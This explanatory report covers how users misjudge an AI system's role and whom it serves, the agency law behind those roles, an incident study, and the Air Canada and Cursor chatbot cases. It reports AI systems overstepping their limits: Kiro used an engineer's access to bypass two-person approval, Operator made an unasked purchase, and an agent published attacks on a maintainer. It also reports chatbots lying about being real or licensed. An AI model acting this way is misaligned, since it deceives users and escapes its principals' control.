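# Advisor, agent or decision-maker: how users misjudge the role of an AI system, and what duties each role carries

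## Four roles for an AI system and the duties attached to each

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may answer a question about baggage fees, suggest a hotel, pay for the room, or turn down a claim for compensation, and companies sell software for all of these jobs under the name "assistant". When people do such jobs, the law places different duties on a clerk at an information desk, a financial adviser, a buyer's representative and an insurance officer who rules on a claim, and they do not always owe those duties to the person in front of them. Users often cannot tell which job an AI system is doing or for whom, and courts and legislatures are still working out how far the rules for people apply to AI.

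Suppose a traveller wants to fly from San Francisco to Seattle for less than $300. *Informing* means giving a person facts and leaving the choice and the action to them. The system might list six flights with their times and prices. *Recommending* means telling the person which option to take, while they still choose and act. The system might suggest the 9 a.m. departure, which the traveller can book or ignore. *Acting* means taking a step with outside effects on a person's behalf, such as sending, buying or deleting. The system might pay for the ticket with the traveller's card. *Deciding* means settling a matter that affects a person, usually for an organization. If the traveller falls ill and asks for a refund, the airline's system might refuse it.

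The boundaries are not always sharp. A list of flights sorted by price is information, but it starts to become a recommendation once one flight carries a "best choice" badge or an airline pays for the top position. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws a single line, between "copilots" that produce content on request and "autopilots" that take actions toward a user's goal. That distinction is reasonable because, as *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out, a person still has to interpret a text and act on it, which limits the harm that text alone can do. But two categories are too few for legal purposes. Advice can carry duties that bare facts do not, and a system that refuses a traveller a refund is not acting on the traveller's behalf.

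### Three mistakes about the same system

The traveller can misjudge the system's role. They may type "find me something for Thursday" expecting a suggestion, but the system buys a ticket. They can also mistake a decision for general information. When an airline's chat system replies that a fare is "not eligible", the traveller may think it is describing the rules and miss the deadline to appeal, although the reply was the airline's decision on their claim.

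Users can also mistake whom the system serves. In a case close to one in *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026), a position paper on AI and agency law, a user instructs Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The software follows the user's wishes and feels like a personal assistant. The paper argues that, legally, the user is at best a customer dealing with the airline. A traveller who misses this may assume that the system has compared other airlines' fares.

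Users can also misjudge a system's authority. The traveller may know that the chatbot acts for the airline and is handling a refund, but wrongly think the airline has authorised it to waive the cancellation fee. The traveller could make a similar mistake with their own booking software by believing that a $300 limit includes seat and baggage charges when the settings cap only the fare.

Correcting one mistake may not correct the others. A "Buy now" button shows that the next step is a purchase, but not that the booking site earns more from one airline than from another. The term "AI agent" adds to the confusion. Engineers use it for a system that pursues a goal through several steps using tools such as a browser or a payment service, without implying any legal status. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists "An AI agent is my Agent" first among common misconceptions, and traces the belief to conversational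 interfaces and commercial branding.

Courts are not bound by such labels. In its notes on the jury definition of agency, the Colorado Judicial Branch cites the rule that neither contract wording nor industry usage controls whether a relationship is one of agency. An AI company therefore does not become its customers' legal representative by advertising a "personal agent", and denying any such relationship in its terms of service will not be decisive if the facts amount to one.

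### How one person comes to act for another

The common law of agency addresses whom a person serves and what they may do in another's name. The United States has no single federal statute on agency, and state laws differ in detail, but courts and legislatures widely accept the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an ordered summary of judge-made law, as authoritative. Section 1.01, as given in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship", a relationship of trust in which the law obliges one side to serve the other's interests. It arises when one person, the principal, signals that they want another person, the agent, to represent them under their control, and the agent agrees. Such a person is a legal agent, which is different from an AI agent.

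Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, divides the definition of legal agency into mutual consent, the right of control, and action on the principal's behalf, and applies it to a bicycle shop. A stranger who sees the shop's job advertisement and starts serving customers is not a legal agent, because the owner never agreed to that person. A volunteer who accepts the owner's request to repair bicycles by the shop's handbook is an agent, since the definition doesn't require pay. A repairer who keeps their own hours, ignores the handbook and works in the alley is not an agent, because the owner has no control over how the work is done.

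Whether an adviser is a legal agent depends on what else the adviser does. In *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, Kleinberger (2011) gives the example of a consultant whom a supermarket chain hires both to advise on new cash registers and to arrange the purchase. The consultant is the chain's legal agent, but the case for agency would be much weaker if the chain did its own buying. *Agents Aren't Agents* applies the same reasoning to software, arguing that a person who uses ChatGPT to research the cheapest flights does not enter an agency relationship because the system takes no action that affects a third party.

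Much of this law exists to protect third parties, the people who deal with a principal through an agent. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if the rules always favoured principals, a principal could keep the profitable contracts an agent made and disown the bad ones, and soon nobody could safely do business with an agent. So the law binds the principal to what the agent does with authority, and it recognises two kinds of authority.

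Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes the agent to act that way. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, since no instruction covers everything. In an Open Casebook example, an assistant is given a five-dollar bill and asked to get coffee, but comes back having charged a $12,000 espresso machine to the shop. The assistant probably had no authority to do that. Riedl and Desai discuss a closer case, in which a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100. Choosing a $95 courier over a $75 one is probably within the agent's discretion. If the agent spends $150 without authority to exceed the limit, the agent has to pay the extra $50.

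*Apparent authority* depends on what the third party sees. Suppose the airline seats a clerk at a desk marked "Refunds" but has privately told the clerk to approve nothing above $200, and the clerk promises the traveller $280. The clerk had no actual authority to make that promise, but it binds the airline under sections 2.03 and 3.03 because the traveller reasonably believed the clerk had authority, and that belief is traceable to the airline's own conduct. A con artist who sets up a false desk in the terminal can create the same belief, but this doesn't bind the airline because the airline did nothing to cause it. Section 2.05 can still make the airline liable if it knew of the deception and didn't take reasonable steps to warn people, and a traveller justifiably relied on the desk.

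Apparent authority therefore determines who bears the loss when someone misjudges a representative's powers. A customer who overestimates the powers of a company's representative can often hold the company to what the representative promised. The rule doesn't protect a principal who misjudges how much freedom their own representative has, so a seller may be able to enforce a purchase the representative made.

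Between principal and agent, the Restatement sets out a group of duties:

- **Loyalty.** Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Sections 8.02 to 8.05 add prohibitions on taking benefits from third parties, dealing with the principal as an adversary, competing with the principal, and misusing the principal's property or confidences.
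- **Care.** Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, and more from an agent with special skills.
- **Obedience.** Section 8.09 confines the agent to actual authority and requires compliance with the principal's lawful instructions.
- **Disclosure.** Section 8.11 requires the agent to keep the principal informed of relevant facts.

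Loyalty is the core duty in the group because it covers what instructions leave out. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal willing to pay $10,000 for 100 widgets sends an agent to buy them. The seller asks only $9,000, but the agent bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has broken the duty even though the principal received what they asked for at the price they named. Under section 8.06, consent can excuse such conduct, but only if the agent acts in good faith, discloses all material facts and deals fairly. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction that the principal could expect. A general waiver that the principal signs without knowing about a commission does not obviously meet that standard.

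### Why software cannot be a legal agent

All of these rules presuppose that the agent is a person. In agency law, a person is any entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, including companies and public bodies. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the official comment to section 1.04, under which a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", in the same class as animals and inanimate objects.

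Part of the reason is that a legal agent agrees to act for the principal, whereas a program runs because someone has started it. Desai and Riedl add that the law controls agents largely through consequences. A human agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable on the contract, lose pay and reimbursement, and face punitive damages for disloyalty. Software has no money to lose and isn't aware of the penalties.

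Powell thinks the Restatement has fallen behind the technology. The comment describes programs "at present", and in Powell's reading its drafters had in mind simple automation, which follows its programming in a structured setting, rather than autonomous systems, which respond to events nobody anticipated. Powell would recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law, either directly or through a software-controlled limited liability company with no human members. Powell describes the technology fairly, and current AI agents fit the description far better than anything available in 2006. But autonomy answers only the objection that a program has no will of its own. It does not give the program assets from which a wronged principal could recover, and Desai and Riedl warn that personhood for software could shield the people behind it from liability.

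*Agents Aren't Agents* goes further and argues that even personhood would not make an AI system a legal agent. The company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all impose rules on its behaviour, and developers' instructions override users' instructions for reasons of safety and security. Such a system cannot give one principal undivided loyalty. The paper also rejects the idea that an AI agent could be a subagent, a helper whom a legal agent appoints, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests ahead of those of the agent who appointed it. The legal agent is therefore the company that uses the AI. If a literary agency uses AI to pitch an author's manuscript to publishers, the agency is the author's legal agent and answers for everything the software does.

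English law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published it in July 2026. Whittaker's (2026) summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, explains that AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. An employer can still be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI.

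Software can still make contracts for people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, has rules for "electronic agents", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads them as suggesting that a consumer purchase by an AI agent can be valid. Under one such provision, the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Despite the name, an "electronic agent" in these statutes is a tool, not a legal agent. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, used the term "automated system" instead in its model law on automated contracting.

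Treating software as an instrument can leave a user with no clear party to recover a loss from. When a human courier agent overspends by $50, the agent owes the money. When booking software overspends by $50, the contract may well stand, and the only party between the traveller and the seller is the company that supplied the software. Whether that company owes the traveller anything depends on its terms, on consumer and negligence law, and on whether a court would regard the company as the traveller's legal agent. Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the agent is the provider, the company that builds the system, because code cannot hold or exceed delegated authority and the provider can.

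Scholars disagree about how much agency law can help. Kolt finds it valuable for identifying problems, but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Desai and Riedl are more hopeful about monitoring, because engineers can build software that reports to its user with little room to do otherwise, whereas a human agent can ignore a duty to report. They propose treating agency law as a list of design goals, and find that loyalty is the one missing from computer science.

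### What each role demands, and how firmly

The table lists the duties that usually come with each role. The last column always names a person or an organization, because software cannot have duties.

| Role | In the flight example | What the law commonly demands | Who must meet the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Lists flights and fares | Reasonable accuracy | The business that presents the information as its own |
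| Recommending | Picks one flight | Care, and disclosure of conflicts of interest | The adviser, where a profession, contract or statute creates the duty |
| Acting | Buys the ticket | Authority and loyalty | The legal agent, if a person or company has become one |
| Deciding | Refuses the refund | Reasons, and a way to contest the outcome | The organization that makes the decision |

A business that gives a customer careless false information has long been liable in some cases for the resulting loss. Attributing a chatbot's words to the business is newer. According to Whittaker's summary, English law will generally impose liability for negligent misrepresentation where a company has held out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. But Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English authority has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal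 person. The attribution is a confident prediction from existing principles, and few cases anywhere support it. The argument for it is also stronger against the deployer, the company that puts a system to use with its customers, than against the developer of a general-purpose model, who, according to the English statement, is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses.

For recommendations, the duties are clearest in professional work. A lawyer, doctor or architect in England owes reasonable skill and care, including when choosing an AI model and checking its output. The duty can even require the use of AI. The statement's example, which Enyo Law reports, is an auditor who fails to use an AI system to look for fraud in a set of similar transactions too large for people to review one by one. Duties to reveal conflicts of interest also depend on the profession. American investment advisers,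 for example, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under federal law. A general-purpose chatbot that picks a flight belongs to no such profession. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and takes the more expensive offer because its company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty. Applying the same conclusion to the software's provider is, for now, an argument by analogy.

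Much the same holds for action in general. Statutes provide a basis for the validity of contracts that software forms, but the duties of authority and loyalty bind an AI company only if it is itself the user's legal agent or if a legislature imposes them, as advocates of a duty of loyalty for AI companies propose. Contracts can also limit these duties. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that agency duties vary by state and that parties can modify them. It also notes that providers use their terms of service to require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap their liability.

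The rules for decisions are clearest where a statute regulates the organization's decision, whatever tool produced it. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, even if it used an algorithm. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's highest court addressed what counts as such a decision in its SCHUFA ruling. Where the regulation permits these decisions on the basis of contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Outside areas like these, there is no general right to reasons from a private company. A refused refund on a $300 fare may not be significant enough for the European rule to apply, which would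 leave the traveller to rely on the contract with the airline and consumer law on cancelled tickets.

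## Unclear roles in 695 recorded AI incidents

Only a small share of mistakes about an AI system's role reach a court. Press reports cover many more, and two public databases collect these reports. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University used both databases to classify how dealings between people and AI agents break down. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts 695 incidents into 12 failure modes. One of these, "unclear agent role", covers 88 incidents.

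The researchers use "agent" broadly because they wanted to compare systems that do little on their own with systems that do a lot. The incidents involve ordinary chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot, as well as software that writes code or spends money.

### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

When the team copied the databases on 17 June 2026, the AIAAIC repository of AI incidents and controversies held 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database held 1,505. The overlap is small. Among 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AI Incident Database entries with "agent" in the title, only six incidents appeared in both.

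Many relevant records do not contain the word "agent", so the team searched in three ways. It checked more than 400 product names against its definition and retrieved every incident involving the 98 that qualified. It also took all records tagged "agentic", and searched titles for "agent" and "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. The researchers then read the linked news reports and excluded 255 records: 135 because the system was not an agent, 52 because no failure or harm had occurred, and 68 because the harm arose outside the interaction, for example in a dispute over training data.

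The team screened 280 of the 2,775 records that its search had not retrieved and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the unretrieved records contain about 230 eligible incidents, so the 695 are perhaps three-quarters of the total. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, which suggests that the categories are adequate even though the counts are incomplete.

The coders assigned each incident an autonomy level based on what people were actually doing when the failure arose. At *low* autonomy, a person steers or shares the work and takes part in every step. At *high* autonomy, the agent takes the lead, and the person only delegates the task, approves proposals or watches. The coders rated 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high.

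Two researchers derived the failure modes by describing what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouping similar descriptions, and revising the groups with the rest of the team over more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes, with "unclear agent role" scoring highest. These figures are high, although the two coders had also written the definitions. They don't measure whether the press reports the coders read were accurate.

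### The 12 failure modes

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| | Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 | 38 |
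| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
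| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a human fails | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| | No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its intended role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 44 |
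| | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or tasks | 49 | 5 | 54 |

The totals add up to 1,142 because one incident can have several labels. Unclear role accounts for 14% of the low-autonomy incidents and 10% of the high-autonomy ones. The raw counts, 63 and 25, exaggerate this difference because the collection contains more low-autonomy incidents.

Every failure mode occurs at both high and low autonomy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure but doesn't prevent it. The evidence for some modes is limited, with only five high-autonomy cases of dependency and six low-autonomy cases of "no timely intervention". The researchers also acknowledge that they built the categories from mostly low-autonomy incidents. This makes it less surprising that the high-autonomy ones needed no category of their own.

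### How the confusion changes with autonomy

When an AI system has little autonomy, confusion about its role mostly starts with a chatbot's false claims about itself in a one-to-one conversation. Some chatbots posed as licensed therapists. In another case, a chatbot on a Meta platform told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment "I'm REAL" and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Meta's guidelines allowed its bots to claim to be real, so the company could not treat the claim as a simple malfunction. In cases like this, the person who believes the false claim is also the one who acts on it.

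At high autonomy, it is also unclear what role an agent is acting in and on whose authority. An agent that posts in a place built for people can be mistaken for a person by a large audience. An agent that replies through a company's official channel can seem to speak for the company, as when customers of the code editor Cursor took a policy invented by its support bot for an official statement. The setting is enough to create these beliefs, even if the agent claims nothing about itself.

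### The GPT-3 bot on Reddit

In autumn 2020 an account named thegentlemetre began answering questions on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with more than 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that it posted once a minute for more than a week. The account got its text from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that few outsiders could use at the time, through an app called Philosopher AI. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, told Gizmodo that a user had reverse-engineered the iPhone version to skip its captcha, the test meant to keep bots out.

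Many of the posts were harmless, and the most popular was a story about people living in elevator shafts. But when someone asked formerly suicidal users for advice, the account replied that parents, teachers and friends had kept its author alive. The comment had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt replies when The Next Web looked. Nothing in the text was unusual or dangerous, but readers were mistaken about who had written it. The question was meant for people who had been suicidal, and readers took the answer seriously only because they thought its author had been.

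These readers were not users of the bot in the ordinary sense, since they had delegated nothing to it and had no settings to check. Human review would not have corrected their mistake either, as a later case on the same site shows. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-generated comments from dozens of undisclosed accounts in r/changemyview, a debating forum. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the team posted more than a thousand comments, some written as if by a rape victim or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The software developer Willison notes that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. Readers were still deceived, so the public setting and the lack of disclosure seem to contribute at least as much as the agent's autonomy to the wide reach of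 this kind of confusion.

Many commenters seemed unaware that the 2020 Reddit account was a bot, but plenty of others called it out, according to Gizmodo. Wang and colleagues instead repeat a press headline's claim that "no one noticed", and add that an engineer identified the bot, not the Reddit users who had talked to it. The writer and entrepreneur Philip Winston began investigating after seeing a Reddit post that marvelled at the speed and length of the replies. Winston took the suspicion to a forum about GPT-3, where another user recognised the style of Philosopher AI. One of the bot's comments, about the monster Cthulhu, also contained the stray label "Phil. AI". Ayfer then confirmed the source and blocked the bot. Some readers had guessed correctly within the week, but they could not prove it, and not everyone who replied in earnest saw their doubts.

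The AI Incident Database's record of the event, *Incident 120*, relies only on The Next Web's report and lists the deployer as "Unknown". Automated labels classify the event as false or misleading information that the AI caused unintentionally, although a person had bypassed a captcha to run the bot. The record has no field for what readers believed about the account or what anyone had told them.

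### Where unclear role meets boundary violation

"Unclear role" covers confusion about whom or what people are dealing with. In "boundary violation", the largest mode with 261 incidents, the agent goes beyond what the user thought they had handed over. This mode makes up about 38% of the incidents at each autonomy level. At low autonomy the breach usually happens within a single exchange. For example, an Asian student asked the image tool Playground AI to make a headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. At high autonomy the agent may take a different kind of action from the one the user wanted, as when OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for a journalist who had only asked it to find some.

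Unclear role and boundary violation overlap partly because of how the researchers drew the line between them. In some incidents, users could not tell what an agent could access or do on their behalf. Snapchat's My AI, for example, told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. This is close to unclear role because the chatbot made a false claim about itself. But Wang and colleagues classified such incidents as boundary violations because they judged that the agent had in each case gone beyond what the user understood they had delegated.

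The choice makes sense for a study of interactions, but it means that 88 is not a count of role misattribution in the sense of a false belief about a system's role, loyalties or authority. The egg buyer expected a recommendation, and the system acted instead. This is a clear mistake about role, but the study uses the case to illustrate boundary violation. Adding the two totals would not give that count either, because some incidents may have both labels and many boundary violations, such as the altered headshot, involve no mistake about role.

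One event can also be a different failure for different people. An agent built on the software OpenClaw submitted code to a Python library, and the library's volunteer maintainer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Wang and colleagues treat this as a boundary violation, since the agent's task was to contribute code. The maintainer's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes an agent "of unknown ownership". He could not know whom the agent had acted for until its operator came forward, which fits the definition of unclear role.

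An AI system can have too much authority even when no user is deceived. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Kiro had used the engineer's permissions to carry out decisions the engineer never made. The study classes this as overextension of delegated authority.

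### What the counts cannot show

Unclear role appears in 13% of the incidents, but this figure doesn't measure how many users misunderstand an AI system, or even how many failures involve such a misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues warn that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that they rarely include failures that organizations catch internally. The number of records also doesn't show how many people were affected. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a popular chatbot can repeat the same error with thousands of people, and editors have to decide how to group such cases.

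Comparisons between autonomy levels can also mislead. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so a difference between low and high autonomy may partly be a difference between old and new products. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving systems that needed approval for their actions and in 54% of those involving fully autonomous ones. These figures do not show that approval steps prevent harm, because 23 of the 25 records in the approval group were security researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability disclosures, which seldom involve a victim. The other two both involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, and to their credit they do not treat the pattern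 as evidence that autonomy is dangerous.

Some kinds of mistake hardly appear in these collections. None of the 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, the situation in which users are most likely to be wrong about whom a system serves. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because they can go unnoticed. A traveller who wrongly believes that an airline's agent has compared other airlines' fares may pay too much and never find out, and no journalist will report it. The registry, at least, also includes few systems that make decisions about people, because Kumar and colleagues leave out conventional classifiers that decide eligibility.

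The largest gap in the evidence is what the user had been told. To establish that someone misjudged a system's role, an investigator needs to know what the system could do and what the person had reason to believe about it. Neither of the two databases behind the Carnegie Mellon study records the agent's autonomy level or whether a person had to approve any of its actions. Kumar and colleagues tried to code how much authority each agent had, but their sources mentioned it too rarely for the results to be usable. Wang and colleagues coded only what press reports supported and did not guess at anyone's state of mind. That was prudent, but a report that a chatbot made false claims about itself does not prove that a given user believed them, and mistakes that nobody mentioned to a reporter are not counted.

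Better records could close part of this gap. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, observe that public databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, because reporting is voluntary. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. With those logs, an investigator could check whether a user had typed "find" or "buy", and whether the agent had announced a purchase before making it. The investigator would still have to ask the user how they had understood the announcement.

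## Air Canada's chatbot and statements made in a company's name

Jake Moffatt kept a screenshot of Air Canada's support chatbot explaining how to claim a discount after a death in the family. Incident databases seldom preserve what an AI system told its user. The explanation was wrong, and in February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay for the error (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The chatbot only gave information and could not sell or approve anything. Moffatt knew it was Air Canada's software but mistook its answer for the airline's policy.

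### The chatbot's answer and the linked page

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel". According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

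Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 Canadian each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a customer could apply for it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38. They applied for the discount on 17 November, well within the 90 days.

Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, asking for $880.

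### Whose statement it was

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though commentators often attribute the theory to the airline.

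Calling the chatbot a representative should have helped Moffatt, because a business is generally responsible for what its representatives tell customers in the course of their work. Rivers did not need that comparison, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it appeared on a static page or in a chat window.

### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

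Moffatt had no lawyer and never named a legal claim. Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong with five elements in Canadian law.

The airline had to owe Moffatt a *duty of care*, and Rivers found that it did, because they had an ordinary relationship between a service provider and a consumer. The statement also had to be *untrue or misleading*. The airline's page contradicted it, and its representative had already admitted the problem.

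The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the decision. Rivers concluded that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but the airline had provided no information about how it was built or tested. Rivers pointed out that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Those are good reasons to think that the customer behaved sensibly, but they do little to show whether the airline was careless. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by a Canadian technology lawyer, suggests that the airline could have described the chatbot's training and testing and argued that the answer was wrong without being negligent.

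The same points support *reasonable reliance* more strongly. The decision does not record whether Moffatt opened the link, although the law firm Lerners says in its summary that Moffatt did not. Moffatt's reliance would have been much harder to defend if they had read the linked page before booking.

On *damage*, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would pay full fare. Rivers added taxes and charges to the $380 fares, calculated that the two flights should have cost $979.48 and that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, and awarded the difference of $650.88. (Two sums in the decision are each wrong by $10 in the airline's favour, and the amounts it lists give a difference of $670.88.) Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

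### Paying for a loss or keeping a promise

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages for misrepresentation. GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises* incorrectly reported that the airline had to "honor the promises" its chatbot made. Damages for misrepresentation put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, whereas enforcing a promise puts them where they would be if the statement had been true.

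Moffatt would have recovered about the same amount whether the claim was for misrepresentation or for breach of a binding promise, because the bereavement fare existed and an accurate answer would probably have led them to request it before flying. If the airline had offered no such fare and the chatbot had invented a $650 discount, a customer who would have paid full fare to attend the funeral anyway would have lost nothing by believing it. A claim for misrepresentation would then bring little or no money, but the airline would owe the $650 if the promise were binding.

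With a human representative, apparent authority could produce that result, because it depends on what the company's own conduct led the customer to believe. Much of what it requires was present in Moffatt's case. Air Canada had placed the chatbot on its site to answer customers' questions, and the reply gave a form and a deadline. Whether Moffatt's belief was reasonable would depend on the same facts as reliance did, including the link. But under apparent authority, Moffatt would not have had to prove carelessness, and the airline could not have defended itself with evidence of thorough testing.

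But the doctrine requires a legal agent, and software cannot be one under the Restatement. A court could extend the rule by analogy or treat the chatbot's words as the company's own offer, which requires no agent. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an early precedent that Barry Sookman cites, a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had made. The judges reasoned that a computer follows only what its programmers supply, so people are at fault when it fails to think as a person would.

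That reasoning applies less well to a language model, because nobody at the company chose the sentence it produced. A customer would also have to show that the chatbot made a promise rather than described a procedure, and that the promise was part of the ticket contract. Negligent misrepresentation was the simpler basis for a claim of a few hundred dollars.

### Cursor's "Sam"

In April 2025 users of Cursor, a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching between computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the email called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that no such policy existed and that an AI system had written the email. By then the supposed rule had spread through developer forums, and some users said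 they were cancelling.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologised and told users they could use several machines. The logouts appear to have come from a software fault on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labelling AI replies in its support email.

Customers who thought Sam was an employee were wrong about both who had written to them and what the policy was. The new label corrects only the first mistake. A customer who knows that software wrote the email still cannot tell whether the rule in it is real, and has good reason to believe it is when the reply comes from the company's official support address.

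The law would also treat the two cases differently. Moffatt wanted the benefit the chatbot had described, but Cursor's customers wanted to be free of a restriction. They had no promise to enforce, so apparent authority does not help them, though misrepresentation might. A developer who bought a second subscription for a laptop because of Sam's email could claim the subscription price as a loss. Someone who cancelled in annoyance would find a financial loss harder to show.

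### Whom the public holds responsible

Most people seem to agree with the tribunal that a company is responsible for what its chatbot says. YouGov surveyed more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets, apparently in 2024, soon after the Air Canada case became news. Of those surveyed, 71% would generally hold a company responsible for incorrect information from its AI chatbot, compared with 76% for errors by customer service staff and 79% for errors on a website. The chatbot figure ranged from 57% in France to 81% in Great Britain.

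When asked who was *most* to blame, 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% chose the chatbot's developer, and only 3% chose the customer. The survey measured attitudes before AI agents came into wide use. Its wording may also have encouraged the main result, since it described the information as provided on the company's behalf, which is the point Air Canada disputed.

### How much weight the decision can bear

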